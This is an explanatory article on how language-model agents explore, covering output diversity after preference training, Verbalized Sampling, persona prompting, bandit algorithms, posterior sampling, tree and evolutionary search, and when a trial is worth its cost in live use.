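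$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Here π<sub>base</sub>(*y*) is the probability that the base model gives answer *y*, and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Suppose training maximizes this reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

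Suppose three repairs to a program work equally well, and the base model proposes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A γ of 2 changes these shares to 78%, 20% and 2%, so the most common repair becomes even more common although it works no better than the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the preference using 6,874 pairs in which raters had judged two answers to the same question equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the matching α would be about 100 times smaller. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and raters may have preferred typical answers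 partly because they were clearer.

The proposed remedy is a prompt that asks for five responses, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample them at random. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. The idea is that a model asked for one joke about coffee gives the most typical one, but if it is asked for a distribution of jokes, even its most typical reply is a varied set.

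In poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. For poems by a 70-billion-parameter model, diversity was 45% in the base version. After preference training, it was 11% when the model was given an ordinary prompt, and Verbalized Sampling raised it to about 30% without retraining.

Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). They compared separate requests, a plain request for a list of five, and Verbalized Sampling:

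| Task | Separate requests | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all of the improvement, and asking for probabilities added little. For stories, asking for probabilities produced almost all of it. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested prompts with and without a request for probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. When asked only for all the answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them within its first 100 attempts, compared with 87% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% without the request for probabilities and 94% with it.

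Asking for a list helps because the model generates each item with the earlier ones in its context. Eight separate requests may all produce the model's most likely repair, but a list of three different repairs must include at least two others.

But listing more options makes no difference if the model then picks its top choice. Models are also poor at choosing randomly. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from its target distribution. The harness can make the random choice instead, as Zhang and colleagues had it do when they simulated conversations. Each reply was drawn from the model's list, either uniformly or according to the stated probabilities. For an agent, though, these probabilities describe how typical an action is, not how likely it is to work.

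### Why copies of a model have similar ideas

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (*Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas*, 2026) compared GPT-4o with people to find out why LLMs produce similar ideas. GPT-4o proposed ten fitness products, one at a time, in each of 99 separate sessions, and 99 people each did the same. They sorted the ideas by area of fitness, the psychological need served and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations.

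A single GPT-4o session produced about as many different combinations as a single person, on average 8.7 compared with 8.4. But ten people together produced about 60 different combinations in 100 ideas, while ten GPT-4o sessions together produced about 39. Across the whole experiment, people produced 206 different combinations and GPT-4o produced 88.

Deng and colleagues propose two causes. One is fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones. It seems to affect people and GPT-4o about equally. The other is that each person knows a different small part of what there is to know, while every copy of a model has the same knowledge. This would explain why adding people produces more new ideas than adding copies.

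The evidence for fixation is weaker. It rests partly on both groups using about 12.5 of the 28 categories in ten ideas, which is far below the maximum, but even picking categories at random would cover only about 19. A session would also look repetitive if GPT-4o drew every idea from the same narrow range, even if its earlier ideas didn't influence the later ones.

Each proposed cause has its own remedy. Giving each session an ordinary persona, such as a college student who loves Zumba, made the model's ideas as varied as people's. Ordinary personas worked better than famous entrepreneurs such as Steve Jobs, perhaps because models associate those entrepreneurs with similar ideas. However, the personas made the ideas within each session more alike, so the researchers had GPT-4o write short titles first, revise them to be more different, and then describe the products. With both remedies, its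 ideas were more varied than people's. The title exercise did not reduce fixation in people.

A harness that starts many attempts at a repair could similarly have one copy of the agent look for the fault in the input data and another look for it in a library. The study doesn't show whether this would improve an agent's results, because it measured the variety of product ideas and not their success.

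### Does more varied text mean better exploration?

Variety can be useful. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 math problems and trained smaller models on them. Those trained on problems from Verbalized Sampling averaged 36.1% on three math benchmarks, compared with 34.3% for plain lists and 30.6% for separate requests. *PRISM* (2026) similarly argues that rare but better answers become harder to find when repeated samples follow the same path.

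The evidence is less favorable for actions. Gurjar and colleagues had a small Llama model list candidate actions in text games and then drew one at random. The agent did substantially worse than when it named just one action. In most game situations, only a few of the many possible actions are useful, so a random draw from a varied list often wastes a turn.

*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) reports a similar result for models that generate physical actions and predict what will follow. At each of 48 decisions, the researchers selected the four or eight most widely spread of 32 candidates. The best of these succeeded no more often than the best of the first four or eight, and their average success rate was lower. In a related test with 16 candidates at each of 48 decisions, selecting a better candidate could have changed the outcome at only six decisions.

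Diversity and coverage can also move in opposite directions. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), several agents worked in parallel and could request help from one another. In the simulated store WebShop, their searches were slightly more alike than those of agents working alone, but together they looked at more distinct products. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, helping one another made their searches more diverse but didn't noticeably increase coverage. Performance improved in both cases, so a diversity score on its own doesn't reliably show how well agents explore.

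An agent may also find something useful and ignore it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes tests in which researchers left a file containing the solution in the environment for a set of command-line tasks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file in only 37% of runs, and changing the temperature made almost no difference. Prompting it to reflect when it discovered the file raised this to 53%. An agent that avoids a file called "solution.sh" may be trying not to cheat, so the result is a little ambiguous. But it shows why sampling more varied actions can't fix every failure to explore.

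### Putting statistics and examples in the prompt

A program can do the record-keeping and arithmetic while the model still makes the choice. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 16 ordinary bandit tasks and two in which the model recommended movies to users with different tastes. The model received either the raw history, a summary of each arm's average reward and number of trials, or the two parts of UCB's score for each arm. In the last case, the model only had to add the two parts for each arm and choose the arm with the largest sum.

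They also tried adding five example runs by UCB to the prompt, and training a model to imitate UCB's choices. The table gives win rates, which are the shares of comparisons with other setups in which a setup earned significantly more reward. For the examples and the training, it shows the best version of each:

| Help given | Gemini 1.5 Flash, bandits | Gemini 1.5 Pro, bandits | Flash, movies | Pro, movies |
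|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 27.7% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Summary | 34.8% | 60.0% | – | – |
| UCB's values | 32.2% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 64.3% |
| Five example runs | 50.2% | 56.4% | 60.7% | 25.0% |
| Training on UCB's choices | 65.6% | – | 89.3% | – |
| UCB itself | 90.6% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

In the ordinary bandits, UCB's values helped no more than a simple summary. They helped a great deal with the movies, where calculating them from the raw history requires a regression for every arm. Two smaller Gemma models gained nothing from UCB's values in the bandits. The example runs helped Flash but made Pro worse, especially with the movies. Nie and colleagues suspect the examples disrupted the larger model's reasoning. After training on UCB's choices, Flash did better than Pro's best result.

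A win rate doesn't measure how much reward a setup earned, and ties don't count as wins, so a small but consistent shortfall can lower it greatly. But the share of rounds in which each setup chose the best arm confirms that the gap was real. Over the first 1,000 rounds of tasks with rewards of 0 or 1, Flash chose the best arm 16.8% of the time when it saw UCB's values and 10.7% of the time with the summary, compared with 65.0% for UCB.

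A program that has calculated UCB's score for every arm can also choose the arm, so the model adds nothing in a bandit whose arms have meaningless names. The model may be worth using when it has information that the statistics leave out, such as the fact that a customer has just asked for a comedy.

### Posterior sampling with a language model

Standard algorithms need a list of arms or states, which most agents don't have. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, keep the steps of posterior sampling but have a language model carry out each one in words. Their agent repeats a cycle:

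1. From a written account of what it knows and how sure it is, the model states one plausible hypothesis about the environment.
2. It acts as if that hypothesis were true until the attempt ends.
3. It rewrites the account in light of what happened.

In the word game Wordle, the account might record that the second letter is A and that the word has no E. The model generates a word that fits, such as "candy", enters its letters and updates the account from the feedback. The agent needs no instruction to explore, because its hypotheses, and therefore its actions, vary while it is uncertain and vary less as it learns.

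With GPT-4o, this agent did better than three other language model agent designs at Wordle and at finding a lock's three-digit code, with eight attempts and 720 possible codes. The best of those three at Wordle did not significantly outperform posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when it used a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

The agent also did well in a bandit with five arms and 100 rounds, but only when the researchers raised the temperature for stating hypotheses to 1.2. At 1 or below, its hypotheses mostly favored the arm with the most successes so far, and it behaved much like a greedy player. So sampling a hypothesis doesn't guarantee exploration, because the model may keep stating the same one.

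A customer service task confirms that a good way of choosing among hypotheses can't make up for a missing one. The agent had 20 turns to ask questions or suggest solutions, starting from GPT-4o's own list of likely causes. Sometimes the list left out the true cause, and the agent had no procedure for adding it. When the researchers made sure the true cause was on the list, the agent did far better than the other designs, though the comparison favors it because the others did not get such a list.

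The method failed in RiverSwim, a standard test of exploration. The agent starts at the downstream end of a river, where it can collect a reward of 0.005 by staying put. A step upstream succeeds only 35% of the time, but the reward at the far end is 1. With just three positions along the river, GPT-4o's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Using o1-mini, an early reasoning model, reduced regret to the level of ordinary posterior sampling, but o1-mini also failed when the river had four positions.

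Arumugam and Griffiths found several causes: the written account grew long, the model left some probability on impossible events, and it planned badly even when its hypothesis was nearly correct. Ordinary posterior sampling avoids these problems by storing probabilities as numbers and calculating the best plan. Newer models may handle longer rivers, but for problems this easy to write down, a conventional program is cheaper and more reliable.

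### Search programs that keep and revisit candidates

In tree search and evolutionary search, the model only proposes candidates, and a program decides which ones to develop. A tree search starts from one situation and has the model propose several next steps. The program scores the results, picks a promising branch, often with a rule like upper confidence bound (UCB), and requests further steps from there. If a branch stops improving, the program can return to an earlier one, even if the model would have continued.

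Evolutionary search works with complete solutions, such as programs. The model receives one or more good solutions and writes a variation, a test scores it, and the best solutions go into a pool for the next round. Suppose an improvement requires three changes, and the model proposes each of them 5% of the time. The chance of proposing all three at once is one in 8,000. If each change improves the score on its own, the search can keep each one as it appears, and it takes about 36 proposals on average to get all three.

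This advantage disappears if the score rises only when all three changes are in place. The valuable condition on four variables that misled models in JafariRaviz and colleagues' tests had the same problem. A program that keeps only the best solution is also greedy, so many evolutionary systems keep some weaker but unusual solutions too.

*Persona Generators* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, to improve a program that writes personas. With standard prompts, the models kept telling jokes about skeletons, atoms and a snail at a car dealership. Jokes based on personas from the improved program covered a wider range. The search optimized for variety, so the result doesn't show that the jokes were funnier.

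DORA Explorer, the system that Gurjar and colleagues introduced in April 2026, uses the same division of labor for single actions. At each step, the model decides whether to explore. If it does, it lists 20 candidate actions, and the program removes any that it has already tried in the same situation. The program then gives each remaining action the score

$$s = 0.8\,m - 0.2\,v$$

where *m* is the average log-probability of the action's tokens and *v* is how much those log-probabilities vary, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. It draws an action with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>λ*s*</sup>, and the model sets λ according to how much exploration seems necessary. With scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, a λ of 1 gives probabilities of 51%, 31% and 19%, while a λ of 10 gives the first action more than 99%.

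These are the average scores in the cooking game, as percentages of the maximum. Tree of Thought is an earlier method in which the model considers several lines of reasoning before it acts:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral Small 22B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, no extra help | 29 | 41 | 62 | 64 |
| Prompt to explore | 23 | 43 | 51 | 62 |
| Tree of Thought | 11 | 15 | 33 | 67 |
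| DORA Explorer | 45 | 50 | 74 | 71 |

Tree of Thought hurt the three smaller models, so considering more branches isn't enough to improve results if the model judges them badly. Much of DORA's benefit probably came from removing repeated actions. In the cooking game, the Llama-3.1 8B agent with DORA got into 185 loops and escaped 19.5% of them, compared with 612 loops and 0.5% without extra help.

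DORA is less capable than a full tree search because it can't return to an earlier situation. Its score also favors actions to which the model assigns high probability, so it is better at helping the agent avoid repetition than at finding good but improbable actions. Even with DORA, all four models did poorly, scoring at most 17% in household tasks and 5% in interactive fiction. The method also needs token probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide.

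Sasso and colleagues describe Intelligent Go-Explore, a system that does return to earlier situations. It records the situations an agent has reached, and GPT-4 picks the ones worth going back to. It solved games that earlier language model agents had failed to solve. This works because a game can restart from a saved position, whereas an agent that has emailed a customer can't return to the point before it sent the email.

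### When one trial pays

Even in a simulation, exploration costs money. Arumugam and Griffiths paid about $1 for GPT-4o to play 100 rounds of a bandit and about $0.11 per attempt at the lock puzzle. A run of their three-position river cost $0.90 with GPT-4o and $7.50 with o1-mini. In live use, a failed attempt can also take up a customer's time, trigger a payment or delete a file, and these may matter more than the cost of computing.

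A trial is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does later. Posterior sampling misses some useful trials because it never takes an action that is certain not to be the best. Arumugam and Griffiths demonstrate this with ten arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. An eleventh arm gives at most 0.5, but the amount reveals which arm is best. Trying the ten arms in turn loses 4.5 units of reward on average before the agent finds the best one. Trying the eleventh arm first identifies it at a loss of about 0.85.

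They also built an agent that estimates each action's expected loss and how much information it would provide, and keeps the ratio of squared loss to information low. This agent chose the eleventh arm immediately, as an ideal player would, which their posterior sampling agent could not do. It also did better at the lock puzzle.

The value of one trial is often easy to estimate. Suppose an agent has a method that works and is considering another. Let *p* be the chance that the new method is better, *g* the gain per use if it is, *l* the loss from the trial if it isn't, and *k* the other costs of the trial. If one trial settles the question and *N* uses would benefit from the answer, the trial pays when

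$$p\,g\,N > (1-p)\,l + k$$

For example, a new way to import a company's data might have a 20% chance of working, in which case it would save $4 on every import. The trial costs $2 in computing, and if it fails, someone spends $10 worth of time cleaning up. The expected saving over *N* imports (the left side) is 0.8*N* dollars, and the expected cost of the trial (the right side) is 0.8 × $10 + $2 = $10, so the trial pays if the company will run at least 13 imports. A greedy agent would never try the new method, because trying it loses an average of $9.20 on a single import.

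The answer depends heavily on how the agent runs the trial:

| Way of finding out | Loss if it fails | Other costs | Imports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask someone who knows | $0 | $1 | 2 |
| Try it on a test copy | $0 | $5 | 7 |
| Try it live, with a fixable error | $10 | $2 | 13 |
| Try it live, with $10,000 of data at risk | $10,000 | $2 | 10,003 |

If results vary at random, the agent learns less from one trial and needs more imports to justify it. The calculation also assumes that the agent uses what it learns, which gpt-oss-120b often failed to do with the solution file.

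### Test copies, dry runs and questions

A test copy lets an agent make mistakes on data that nobody needs. A coding agent can work on a separate branch of a program, and a database agent can work on a duplicate of the database. The copy has to be isolated, because a duplicate billing system still connected to the email server can send real bills. It also has to resemble the original closely enough for success in the copy to predict success in the original.

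Imperfect test copies are especially problematic when the possible loss is large. Suppose the new import method has a 20% chance of being safe, and the test copy reveals 90% of unsafe methods. Of 100 such methods, all 20 safe ones would pass, along with 8 of the 80 unsafe ones. A method that passes still has a 29% chance of destroying the data, so the agent would also need a backup to restore the data, with only a delay, if the method fails.

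A dry run uses fewer resources and lists what a command would change without changing it. It works well for moving files or updating servers, where the direct effects matter most. For an email, it can show the text and the recipients, but not how the recipients will react.

Like the eleventh arm, asking the user achieves nothing directly but may prevent many failed attempts. The best questions are about things the user knows and the agent can't easily find out, such as whether anyone still needs an old folder. If an agent asks about every small step, the questions become a bigger burden than the mistakes they prevent, and users may start approving requests without reading them.

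### Exploring less in live use

Tests usually carry little or no penalty for a failed attempt. When there is no penalty, the right side of the formula is zero, and any chance of improvement is worth a trial. An agent that leaves options untried in such a test is making a mistake, but the same behavior may be correct in live use. Search methods that depend on many attempts also rely on the rejected ones having no lasting effects. This works when eight copies of a coding agent each write a patch and a program keeps the best one, but not when eight copies of a travel-booking agent each buy a ticket, because all eight purchases go through.

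Live tasks also often give the agent fewer chances to use what it learns. A benchmark may have hundreds of rounds, while a user may need a task done only once. If the harness doesn't save what the agent learned, the benefit ends with the session, so *N* is small even for a user who needs the task often.

The right amount of exploration also depends on whether customers share the results. A customer who will run three imports loses an average of $7.60 by trying the new method. But if 5,000 customers each run three imports, and one trial settles the question for all of them, that trial is worth almost $12,000. Each customer would prefer that someone else ran it, and the same problem makes greedy users of a shared system abandon good options. The company that runs the agent can avoid this problem by testing the method once on a copy and adding the result to every agent's instructions, which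 gives the individual agents less reason to explore.
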